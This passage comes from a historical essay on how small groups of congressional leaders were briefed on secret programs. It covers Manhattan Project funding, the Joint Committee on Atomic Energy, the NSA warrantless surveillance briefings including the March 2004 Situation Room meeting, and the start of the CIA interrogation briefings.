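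Engel had leverage because he could still make a speech on the House floor. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves remembered spending much of an afternoon with Stimson over a letter meant to prevent a speech about waste. Patterson suggested showing Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Stimson and Taber eventually persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, but they had to promise him a visit to some of the project's installations.

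The visit took place in May 1945, after Roosevelt's death and with Truman's approval. Groves showed Engel, Taber, the committee's chairman Clarence Cannon and two other House appropriators around Oak Ridge for two days. They left satisfied that the money had been well spent and ready to support the next year's request. Groves later wrote that they had even asked whether he needed more, a story Edmondson treats with some caution. She found no record of what Engel thought. The Senate's appropriators had to wait until Japan surrendered, when a group of them toured the plutonium works in Washington State.

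A congressman who had not been let in on the secret got the House's appropriators into the site more than a year after his own leaders had promised their support. He used a threat that those leaders had given up when they promised silence. But he got only a guided tour, late in the project, and had no real chance to stop it.

### Did the leaders agree to the weapon's use?

Stimson asked the leaders for money and secrecy, and they plainly agreed to both. It is harder to say what they agreed to about using the bomb. Bush described its power and Marshall discussed its place in strategy, in the middle of a world war, so the leaders must have understood that the Army was building it as a weapon and might use it. But expecting that it might be used is not the same as agreeing to a particular attack. In the surviving accounts, nobody asks the leaders about targets, a warning or a demonstration,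 and in February 1944 there was no finished weapon to make such questions urgent.

When those questions arose, no sitting member of Congress took part. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise on atomic policy. It recommended using the bomb against Japan without prior warning. James Byrnes, who represented Truman on the committee, had served in both chambers of Congress but had left the Senate in 1941. Officials had a plausible legal reason for leaving Congress out, because it had declared war in 1941 and the choice of weapons was ordinarily the commander in chief's. On that reasoning, the authority to use the bomb came from the declaration of war and the president's own powers, and the 1944 briefings did not add to it.

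Consent to the funding was also incomplete. The seven leaders could not provide it themselves, because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under appropriations made by law. They needed a majority in each chamber, and they got it from members who thought they were voting for faster munitions production.

Thomas, one of the senators at the Senate briefing, seems to have felt the difficulty. He wrote to Groves for help in compiling a legislative history of the bomb, partly to answer questions about how such a large sum could be used without the knowledge of Congress (Thomas, 1944). Although he had known about the bomb since the briefing, he accepted that Congress had not, and he had to ask the general who ran the project for a statement of what had happened. The archive dates the letter to 10 June 1944, which is hard to credit because Thomas looks back on the briefing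 in it and plans a document for public deposit about a bomb that was then secret.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress could debate atomic energy openly once the bombings had made the project public. Truman at first supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission very wide powers over atomic energy. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, describes how Groves and Bush defended those powers at House hearings in October 1945 while many of the project's scientists protested. The Senate set up its own inquiry under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, and the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) began hearings in late November. This led to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, signed by Truman on 1 August, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee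 the commission for Congress.

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from the same party in each chamber's group. A 2026 proposal for a joint select committee on AI would also draw members from both chambers. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. The committee could hire its own experts, subpoena witnesses and borrow staff from other parts of the government. Both chambers had to send it all bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy, and it could report bills back to them, which was very unusual because joint committees of Congress usually only study or coordinate. From 1954 the commission also needed authorizing legislation before it could build major new plants, and from 1963 this requirement covered its whole budget.

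The committee's influence was clearest on nuclear weapons in Europe. By 1960 the United States had stationed bombs with allied air forces there, on condition that Americans kept custody of them. Committee members toured NATO bases late that year with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied fighters standing ready with American bombs aboard and, in one case, guarded only by a young American soldier with a rifle, who could have done little to stop the pilots from taking off. The committee sent President John Kennedy a critical report in February 1961, and the weapons laboratories showed that they could fit the bombs with coded locks. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, although some officers worried that the locks would hinder the weapons' use in wartime.

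The committee does not deserve all the credit, since analysts at the RAND Corporation had suggested something similar in the 1950s and Kennedy's science adviser was in favor. But it is hard to imagine the leaders of 1944 doing anything comparable. The committee's members went to see for themselves with a physicist who understood what he was seeing. They could then tell a president that his own forces' arrangements did not work, and they did all this without publishing the details.

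### Overseer and promoter

The committee more often pushed the executive to do more. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and a majority of the commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, lobbied Truman hard for the bomb. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, uses the heading "the military-Congressional alliance" for part of this episode. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the bomb, so he might well have done so without the committee.

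The committee helped write the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for reactor accidents. It also kept supporting a nuclear-powered bomber, on which the government spent about $1 billion before Kennedy canceled it in 1961. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee had become perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress, and that it helped govern atomic energy as much as it supervised those who did.

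This is a serious criticism, and the committee's design made the problem worse. Ordinarily, House and Senate committees examine a bill separately, so one may notice what the other missed, but the joint committee's 18 members advised both chambers. They also held most of the secrets, so a colleague who doubted their advice had little information with which to challenge it. Members who had spent years building up the atomic program were in effect reviewing their own work.

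Similar complaints about the commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, led Congress to abolish it in 1974 and divide its functions. In January 1977 the House took away the joint committee's power over legislation and divided its work among several ordinary committees. The Senate made similar changes soon afterwards, and a statute formally abolished the joint committee later that year.

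### Scoring the two arrangements

| Condition | The seven leaders, 1944 | The Joint Committee, 1946–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None from Congress for this purpose; Roosevelt decided that officials should brief them | Public statute covering oversight and legislation |
| Information | Good on purpose, cost and expected power, but only after the Army had been building for over a year | A continuing right to it, with gaps on military matters in the early years |
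| Access to advice | None independent of the War Department | Its own staff and outside experts |
| Power to refuse | Real, because the project needed money | Strong over laws and, increasingly, over budgets |
| Reliable record | Mostly the executive's diaries and memoranda | The committee's own files and hearings, many of them secret |
| Later review | Possible after August 1945, when the money was spent | Slow, but Congress eventually abolished the committee |

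The leaders of 1944 had more power to refuse than one might expect. Unlike a president briefing the Gang of Eight, Stimson needed something from his listeners. If Rayburn had said no, the department would have had to find hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere or explain itself to many more people. Its transfers between accounts show that it could find some money elsewhere, but probably not enough to finish the bomb on schedule. The leaders' agreement was therefore real consent to help with the money, given by men who knew what it was for. But they had no authority to consent for the rest of Congress, and they had agreed to keep other members from learning enough to decide for themselves.

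They had no independent advice either. Edmondson relates that someone telephoned one of the senators an hour before the meeting to invite him and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission". Rayburn had never heard of Bush. They judged whether Stimson and Marshall seemed trustworthy, but they had no way to judge whether the bomb would work or what it ought to cost. The members also deliberately kept the matter out of their own papers, which is one reason so much of the story comes from the officials who wanted the money.

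The case for telling so few was the danger of leaks, which was real even among the seven. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn asked the reporter, as a good American, not to print what he had heard, and the reporter didn't. There was also a leak from the larger committee in November 1949, when one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, disclosed the secret work on the hydrogen bomb while arguing for more secrecy in a television discussion. But about 120,000 people worked at the wartime project's sites by early 1945, and Aftergood (2014) notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Telling a dozen more members of Congress, and a lawyer and a physicist to help them, would have added little to the risk the Army was already taking, although a politician's indiscretion would have been more likely to reach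 the newspapers.

The Joint Committee does better on every condition, but it was still a small group deciding for everyone else. As late as 1949 its members did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, and McMahon complained about this in public. Until Congress revised the Act in 1954, the commission had to keep the committee informed, but the Defense Department, which made the war plans, did not. The 1946 Act also let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required. Congress had gained considerable influence over how the government built, paid for and guarded nuclear weapons, but it left the decision to use them with the president.

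## Warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2007

The intelligence committees of 2001 had the same legal claim to full and current information as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy before them. Yet for more than four years most of their members did not know that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' communications without court orders. At first the White House told only a few members, chiefly the committees' four leaders. In March 2004, when the Justice Department would not certify part of the program as lawful, the White House called in all eight congressional leaders. An official who was there later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Three of the eight deny there was any such agreement.

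### The program and the law it bypassed

President George W. Bush signed the first authorization for the President's Surveillance Program on 4 October 2001, 23 days after the September 11 attacks. The inspectors general of five departments and agencies (2009) described the program's scope in a classified report that the government later released in part. The NSA could intercept the content of international telephone and internet communications, including those of Americans, and collect metadata, which records who contacted whom but not what they said. Bush renewed the authorization every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. After *The New York Times* exposed part of the program in December 2005, the administration confirmed only that it intercepted international communications of people it linked to al-Qaeda. It called that part the Terrorist Surveillance Program, and the two names later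 caused much confusion about what members of Congress had agreed to.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required officials to obtain an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. It made such surveillance a crime unless a statute authorized it. Congress was openly amending FISA in the same month that Bush decided to bypass it. The Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which changed FISA, by 98 votes to 1 on 25 October 2001, according to the *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, written by his staff (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014).

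On the same day, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gave the first congressional briefing on the program to each party's leader on the two intelligence committees: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi in the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby in the Senate. Bush had signed the authorization three weeks earlier, so the four were told about a program already under way. They could not have read the Justice Department's legal opinion on it, even if officials had been willing to share it, because its author did not finish it until 2 November.

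### Forty-nine briefings

The inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives the NSA's count of about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 of them took place before the press disclosed the program in December 2005. The other 32 or so took place in the next 13 months, so they are not evidence that anyone agreed to the program while it was secret.

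Any one leader also received far fewer briefings than the total suggests. Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. Adler and colleagues list briefings for the committee's leaders that month and in July 2003, March 2004, February 2005 and September 2005. Those were five briefings in nearly three years, during which Bush renewed the authorization about two dozen times. The leaders of the two parties in each chamber did not join the briefings until March 2004. According to emptywheel's blog post *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), which goes through the official list of dates and names, that was the only time all eight received the same briefing.

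The briefings seem to have been mainly about operations. Jane Harman, who succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat, first attended in January 2003. *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (emptywheel, 2008) quotes her recollection of hearing about the "operational details" of an effort to track al-Qaeda through access points inside the American telephone network.

The other committee members continued to work without this information. On 17 October 2002 Hayden testified in public to both committees, which were jointly investigating the September 11 attacks, and urged members to ask their constituents where to draw the line between security and liberty. Rockefeller's staff counted 31 members, out of 35 on the two committees, who did not know that the president had moved that line a year earlier. Distrust can hardly explain why they weren't told, because Hayden had briefed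 the House committee on 2 October 2001 about an expansion of NSA surveillance that he had ordered under his existing powers. Pelosi wrote to him that month with questions about his authority, according to the Office of Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*. Two days after the briefing, Bush signed the much larger program, and briefings were limited to four members.

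### Four, eight or everyone

In a letter to Bush on 4 January 2006, Harman argued that the law entitled all members of the House committee to the briefing that six of them had requested on 17 December. The exception for the eight covers only covert action, she argued, and the NSA program existed to collect intelligence. She added that Congress had already chosen the committees as a small, cleared group to oversee intelligence for everyone else. She therefore called briefing only their leaders a "continuing violation" of the National Security Act.

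Two weeks later Cumming (2006), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the same provisions in the memorandum *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* and concluded that restricted briefings on a collection program appeared to be "inconsistent with the law". beSpacific used the phrase in its headline, *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying "Inconsistent With the Law" Says CRS*.

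Even if the administration had called the program a covert action, the law would have required it to tell eight leaders, and until March 2004 it had regularly told only four. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, made this point, according to emptywheel. The administration's remaining argument was the "due regard" clause, a weak basis for hiding an entire program from 31 members for years.

No law provided for these briefings, which also weakens the claim that the leaders consented for Congress. When Congress voted in 1980 to let presidents limit briefings to eight members, it was dealing with secret operations abroad. It had passed a separate law on domestic wiretapping two years earlier.

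Harman had attended briefings for three years before she wrote that she had reviewed the law and "now" believed this way of informing Congress to be illegal. Fox News reminded her that on 21 December 2005 she had also called the program essential. She could consistently think the program valuable and the way Congress was told about it unlawful. Hayden was apparently willing to brief the whole House committee the day after Bush confirmed the program's existence, but Harman (2006) said in February that Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, had refused permission.

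### Rockefeller's letter and three replies

On 17 July 2003, after his second briefing and well before the disclosure, Rockefeller handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney expressing his doubts. In the letter, much of which Adler and colleagues reprint, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, since he could not consult staff or counsel on his own, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He was also more worried about where the administration was heading because the program reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project led by John Poindexter to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism.

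Rockefeller had first spoken to the committee's minority staff director, without revealing what the briefing was about. According to James Risen's book *State of War*, which Rockefeller's staff cite, administration officials told the senator he had to write the letter himself. Cheney never answered it, and Rockefeller kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that pretending to be helpless is not one of them. He also said that Rockefeller had repeatedly expressed support for the program to Cheney. Roberts was partly right. Rockefeller could have demanded an answer, tried to recruit the other three leaders or asked for a committee vote, though each would have been hard without revealing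 the secret. His staff do not describe a second letter. But Rockefeller's failure to do more to stop the program did not amount to agreeing to it.

Cheney replied that Rockefeller had been protecting himself. In a January 2009 interview with CBS, reprinted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, he said that "everybody in the room signed up to it" and that nobody objected. He added that Rockefeller couldn't find his own copy and had to ask Cheney's office for one. The meeting Cheney described, at which he asked the leadership whether to continue, was probably the one in March 2004. In December 2008 he had told Fox News, in remarks quoted in emptywheel's *Is Cheney Relying on Gonzales Retroactive Notes* (2008), that officials brought in the party leaders only when a controversy arose in 2004. If so, Rockefeller's conduct at that meeting doesn't show what he thought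 in July 2003.

Rockefeller's motive makes little difference, though Cheney may still be right about it, since politicians do write letters with future inquiries in mind. From July 2003 Cheney had written notice that one of the four members being briefed did not endorse the program and could not judge it without help. He could have offered that help or asked Rockefeller to make up his mind, but did neither.

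Hayden told the inspectors general that no member at any briefing had suggested that the NSA should stop. Rockefeller's letter is consistent with this, since it asks for information and advice but does not ask anyone to stop. Members had no reason to think that officials were waiting for their permission, so it is unsurprising that none suggested stopping.

### One lawyer for the whole program

The executive branch's legal review had the same fault that Rockefeller complained of. From October 2001 until May 2003, the White House told only one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about the program, a deputy named John Yoo. The office normally has several lawyers check every opinion. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the press long afterwards that Yoo had worked on the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he heard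 of the program. He later asked the White House to let his deputy and his chief of staff into the program, but it did not.

Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. He did not mention a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime surveillance and chosen to limit it. He also did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case and a leading authority on what a president may do against the wishes of Congress. He described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

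When Yoo left, Patrick Philbin took over his role and by August 2003 was taking concerns to Ashcroft. He persuaded the White House to let Jack Goldsmith, the office's new head, into the program, and in December the two men told the White House that the program might not survive in its current form. Within months, they had found problems that nobody had caught in almost two years. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on Yoo alone "extraordinary and inappropriate".

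Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the authorizations while misunderstanding some of the activities they covered. The NSA's briefers may have described those activities to members of Congress more accurately than Yoo described them to Ashcroft. But four legislators without lawyers are unlikely to have understood the legal position better than the attorney general did.

Officials valued Ashcroft's signature for more than its legal content. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that no law required the signature, but that it would reassure the NSA and the private companies that were helping. He said it would also be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program. The White House was thus creating a record to protect itself, as Cheney accused Rockefeller of doing.

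### The Situation Room, 10 March 2004

By early March 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin had concluded that part of the program had no legal basis. The Justice Department did not say publicly which part. Rockefeller's staff, relying on a draft NSA report leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, identify it as the bulk collection of email metadata. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with the two lawyers, and so did Ashcroft when Comey met him on 4 March. Ashcroft fell gravely ill later that day, which left Comey as acting attorney general. The program's authorization was due to expire on 11 March. On 9 March Comey told the White House that he could not support renewing certain activities unless the White House changed them, and Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives.

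On the morning of Wednesday 10 March, Bush told Cheney to call in the congressional leaders. Early that afternoon Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin went over their objections again and held to them. Nobody invited them or anyone else from their department to the meeting with the leaders. At about four or five o'clock the eight met in the White House Situation Room with Cheney, Card, Gonzales, Hayden and the CIA's two most senior officials.

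Most of what the public knows about the next hour or so comes from Gonzales's notes, as quoted by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General in its *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. III* (2009). Bush appeared briefly to say that the meeting was important. Cheney chaired the meeting and said they were there to discuss legislation to continue the program. Hayden explained the collection. The briefers then left, and the others talked about the need for a new law. Cheney read some draft language aloud, but Gonzales did not write it down.

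The eight learned that Comey was refusing to certify the program. According to the notes, Roberts said that if so, Comey "should be fired". It is much less clear what they heard about Comey's reasons. The government has redacted an answer Gonzales gave on the subject, and the inspector general found nothing more in the notes about the basis for the department's concerns. Gonzales later explained that he and his colleagues had left the department out because they wanted to tell the leaders that a "legislative fix" was necessary, not to describe or settle the legal dispute. But the leaders could not sensibly decide whether to let the program continue without knowing what was wrong with it, which department officials nearby could have told them.

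Card said it would be hard to explain another attack that this tool could have stopped. He asked whether anyone had reservations, and Gonzales wrote that "no one spoke up raising an objection". Cheney then said he was hearing that they should go forward for 30 to 45 days and see whether there was a legislative fix.

### What officials did with the leaders' answer

The White House used this answer the same evening. Gonzales said that Bush sent him and Card to see Ashcroft in intensive care after the meeting. But Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, remembered hearing about the hospital visit during the meeting. Card called the hospital at 6:20, and he and Bush reached Ashcroft's wife at 6:45. Comey learned of the plan at about seven and raced to the hospital. According to the notes of the FBI agents guarding the room, Gonzales and Card walked in at 7:35 with the new authorization in an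 envelope.

Comey told investigators that Gonzales said, "We have arranged for a legislative remediation", and that Congress was going to fix the problem. Gonzales did not recall saying this, but thought he might have said that officials had met with the leaders to pursue a fix. He later testified that he had gone there because it was important for Ashcroft to know the leadership's views. Ashcroft lifted his head, set out the department's objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Ashcroft also said, according to notes by FBI director Robert Mueller, that the White House's secrecy rules had barred him from getting the advice he needed. The visitors left at 7:40. Comey argued his case at the White House at about eleven that night, without success.

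Bush signed a new authorization the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, had asked Hayden whether the NSA would carry on without the Justice Department. Hayden told the inspector general that three things persuaded him to do so: the support of the members of Congress he had briefed, the department's approvals in earlier years, and the advice of the NSA's own lawyers. The eight members' support thus partly substituted for a missing legal opinion, and the notes contain no record of anyone telling them it might be used that way. Hayden may not have heard them give their views, since he was one of the briefers and Gonzales wrote that the briefers left before the discussion of legislation.

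The new authorization also went beyond Cheney's summary. It ran for 56 days, until 6 May, rather than 30 to 45, and it declared for the first time that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode FISA.

Opposition inside the executive branch mattered far more than anything said in the Situation Room. Comey, Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Comey and Mueller each met Bush on 12 March, and Comey thought the president had not been fully informed of the Justice Department's concerns. On 16 March Comey wrote to Gonzales that the program raised "serious issues" about notifying Congress, above all because its legal basis was now the president's decision to override an Act of Congress. Gonzales replied in a stiff letter that the president had settled the legal question. The next day Bush decided to modify some of the program's activities and stop others.

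### Was there a consensus?

The public heard about the meeting three years later, on 24 July 2007, when Gonzales, by then attorney general, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said the "consensus in the room" among the leaders had been to continue, at least for now, despite Comey's objections. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader in 2004, contradicted him the same day. The table's second column gives what Gonzales wrote in March 2004. The third draws on the inspector general, a press report that The New York Sun ran as *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program*, and an article quoted in emptywheel's *Did Harman Approve of the Illegal Domestic Wiretap Program* (2007).

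| Leader | In Gonzales's notes | In public, July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis Hastert (R), Speaker | Now felt an obligation to use something that censors have blacked out | No statement in these accounts |
| Pat Roberts (R), Senate committee | The same; Comey should be fired if he would not certify | No statement in these accounts |
| Bill Frist (R), Senate majority leader | No comment quoted | Remembered the briefing; neither confirmed nor denied the outcome |
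| Porter Goss (R), House committee | No comment quoted | Did not recall anyone saying the program must end |
| Tom Daschle (D), Senate minority leader | Impossible to pass a law without great publicity | Denied there was a consensus |
| Jay Rockefeller (D), Senate committee | Concerned about privacy safeguards; officials told him of 39 steps the NSA took | Called Gonzales's testimony "untruthful" |
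| Nancy Pelosi (D), House minority leader | Worried about giving the president "total discretion"; wanted any law to need renewal; said everyone was comfortable | Said she had made her disagreement clear |
| Jane Harman (D), House committee | Another branch should have a role, perhaps the FISA court | Said there was only one program, and that Gonzales was declassifying selectively |

Pelosi's spokesman denied that she had supported continuing the program, but did not dispute that a majority of those present had. Another spokesman said she had opposed continuing it without oversight by the Justice Department or the FISA court. Most of the eight were therefore probably willing to let the program run for some weeks while the administration sought a law, but at least one was not. Gonzales's own notes are hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody objected, unless he took Harman's and Pelosi's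 concerns to be about the future law rather than the next few weeks.

Harman disagreed with Gonzales on a different matter, Gonzales's testimony that the dispute with Comey concerned "other intelligence activities" and not the Terrorist Surveillance Program. Harman replied that the program had different parts but was a single program. CBS News reported in *Documents Contradict Gonzales Testimony* that a May 2006 memorandum from the director of national intelligence also listed the March 2004 meeting as a briefing on the Terrorist Surveillance Program. The inspector general concluded in 2009 that Gonzales had not meant to mislead Congress, but that his testimony was confusing and inaccurate and had the effect of misleading it, since Bush had authorized all the activities in one document.

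The dispute over names affects what the eight knew and approved. If they thought they were discussing calls to and from al-Qaeda suspects, any approval they gave would not cover the bulk collection of email records. If they understood the program as a whole, they may not have known which part Comey thought illegal.

Cheney and Gonzales both said that the leaders had agreed, but they differed on what the leaders had agreed to. Cheney told CBS that he had asked the leaders whether the administration needed to come to Congress for authorization, and that they had said no. He had made a similar claim in 2005, soon after the disclosure, when he described a consensus that legislation "would not be helpful" in PBS's *Vice President Cheney Defends Government's Wiretapping Program*. But in Gonzales's notes, Cheney proposes discussing legislation at the start of the meeting and looking for some at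 the end. Only Daschle's remark about publicity gives Cheney's version any support.

### A spiral notebook

Bush told Gonzales to write an account of the meeting. Because of a later complaint about security, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated how he did so and published its findings in *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008). Gonzales took no notes in the Situation Room. He wrote them in a spiral notebook a few days later, probably at the weekend, and said he meant to record the leaders' reactions. By then he had been to the hospital, signed the certification that Comey refused to give, and seen the Justice Department come close to mass resignations, so he had a strong reason to remember the leaders as agreeable.

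Gonzales wrote the notes in one sitting, except for one line in the passage about Pelosi. He left a gap there and filled it in a day or so later, after remembering what she had said: "Pelosi said tell DAG that everyone is comfortable and the program should go forward." The DAG was Comey, the deputy attorney general. This is the clearest statement of consent attributed to any Democrat at the meeting, though it fits oddly with the rest of the passage, in which Pelosi worries about the president's discretion. Gonzales may have remembered correctly, but nobody else's notes have come to light to check the line against.

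Gonzales took the notes with him when he became attorney general in February 2005. The inspector general concluded that he carried them home in his briefcase, although they contained some of the government's most closely held secrets, and later kept them in an office safe that several people without the right clearances could access. In 2007 he was at first unsure where they were, but he found them and used them to prepare for hearings in Congress that July. His testimony therefore does not corroborate the notes.

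The inspector general did not interview any of the eight about the meeting, considering that beyond the scope of the review. In December 2014, Adler and colleagues wrote that the government had released no official record of the briefing beyond the fact that it took place. The passages from Gonzales's notes became public only later, when the department declassified parts of its 2009 report.

### How far the six conditions were met

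The leaders had no mandate, because Congress had openly decided in FISA how the government could conduct this kind of surveillance. Four or eight members could not privately excuse officials from obeying that law. In May 2004 the Justice Department adopted a different theory, that Congress had permitted some of the surveillance when it authorized military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. If that theory was right, the authority came from a public vote in 2001, and the briefings added no further authority.

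The leaders' information was mostly about how the program worked and why it was valuable. The inspectors general later found that most intelligence officials had difficulty citing specific cases in which it had directly contributed to a success, and that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. There is no sign that the leaders saw the legal opinions, and in March 2004 they did not hear from the lawyers who disputed those opinions. They had no independent advice, and Rockefeller's letter shows that he, at least, knew how much this mattered.

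It is less clear whether the leaders had the power to refuse. Until March 2004 officials were telling them about a program that would continue whatever they said. On 10 March the White House needed their help to pass a new law and their support to set against the Justice Department's refusal, much as Henry Stimson had needed money from Congress in 1944. If the eight had firmly said no, Hayden would have lost the first of his three reasons for carrying on, and Bush would have faced opposition from the leaders of Congress as well as his own lawyers. They may have had more influence that afternoon than at any other restricted briefing on the program. But they had perhaps two hours at most to discuss it, and apparently did not know that Hayden would rely on their answer the next day.

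The record is badly inadequate, for the reasons given above. Rockefeller's letter is better evidence than Gonzales's notes because Rockefeller wrote it in his own words on the day of his briefing and sent it to Vice President Cheney. The congressional leaders briefed in March 2004 left nothing comparable.

A newspaper article, not the briefings, led to the extensive later review, which included hearings and an inquiry by the inspectors general. Congress passed temporary surveillance legislation in August 2007 and a fuller law in July 2008. The 2008 Act gave the government wider power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged, though it also tightened the rule that surveillance must follow the statutes. It protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their past cooperation, which is the nearest Congress came to ratifying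 the earlier surveillance. Members voted on these provisions in public, four years after Cheney had read draft legislation aloud to eight of them in the Situation Room.

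## CIA interrogation, 2002 to 2009: what members say they were told

On 4 September 2002, CIA officers briefed Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi on an interrogation program that most of Congress knew nothing about. Since March, the CIA had been holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be one of al-Qaeda's top leaders. Interrogators had already waterboarded him, strapping him down and pouring water over his face to make him feel he was drowning. Goss, Pelosi and the CIA have since given different accounts of whether the briefers told them about the waterboarding.

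More documents exist on this case than on the surveillance briefings, including a CIA list of 40 briefings, a senator's notebooks, a congresswoman's letter and a Senate study of more than 6,700 pages. It is fairly clear from these documents who attended which briefing, but much less clear what anyone said there.

### Which briefings came after the act

Six days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a covert action order authorizing the CIA to capture and detain people who threatened Americans. The order did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved the use of ten coercive methods on Abu Zubaydah. The CIA came to call these methods "enhanced interrogation techniques". The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders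 were told of CIA's methods* reports that interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

The table lists these events alongside the dates in the CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), the list the agency sent to Congress in May 2009. It also draws on *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), the dissent by Republican members of the Senate committee.

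| Date | Event | Time since 4 August 2002 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2001 | Bush authorizes secret capture and detention | Before | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| April 2002 | First "aggressive" interrogation of Abu Zubaydah | Before | Chambliss and colleagues |
| 1 August 2002 | Justice Department approves ten techniques | Before | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| 4 August 2002 | Harsher interrogation under way, going by the date of a CIA cable | Starting point | Chambliss and colleagues |
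| 4 September 2002 | Briefing for Goss and Pelosi (House) | 31 days | CIA |
| 27 September 2002 | Briefing for Bob Graham and Richard Shelby (Senate) | 54 days | CIA |
| 4 February 2003 | Briefing for Pat Roberts (Senate); Jay Rockefeller briefed separately later | 6 months | CIA |
| 5 February 2003 | Briefing for Goss and Jane Harman (House) | 6 months | CIA |
| 4 September 2003 | Slide presentations for the same four leaders | 13 months | CIA |
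| 13 and 15 July 2004 | Briefings for the same four, following an inspector general's review | 23 months | CIA |
| 31 October 2005 | Briefing for Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader | Almost 39 months | CIA |
| 6 September 2006 | Briefings for both full committees | 49 months | CIA |

Every briefing on the list came after interrogators had started using the approved techniques. The House leaders were briefed only a month later, and Congress was in recess for much of that month, so Chambliss and colleagues argue that the delay was not an attempt to avoid oversight. They point out that the CIA had told the Senate committee in November 2001 that it was unsure what the limits on interrogation were, and that CIA lawyers had discussed the subject with committee staff in February 2002. But telling a committee that the limits are unclear is very different from telling it that interrogators are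 about to waterboard a prisoner.

The full intelligence committees waited four years to be told about the program. The CIA's director told the Senate committee only hours before Bush announced it on 6 September 2006 (Senate Intelligence Committee 2014). By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Judicial Watch, which sued for the briefing records, counts at least 68 members of Congress briefed between 2001 and 2007. But only 18 of the 40 briefings on the CIA's own list took place before the announcement, and they reached 13 members.

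### Pelosi, Goss and the first briefing

In April 2009 President Barack Obama released several of the Justice Department's opinions on interrogation, and critics of the new administration asked what leading Democrats had known. Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, said in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009) that she had attended one briefing, on techniques that the administration "was considering using in the future". The briefers told her that lawyers at the CIA and the Justice Department had found the techniques legal. Her spokesman went a little further in Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009), saying that the briefers had described waterboarding as not yet used. If they did, they misled her, because the CIA had used it the month before the briefing.

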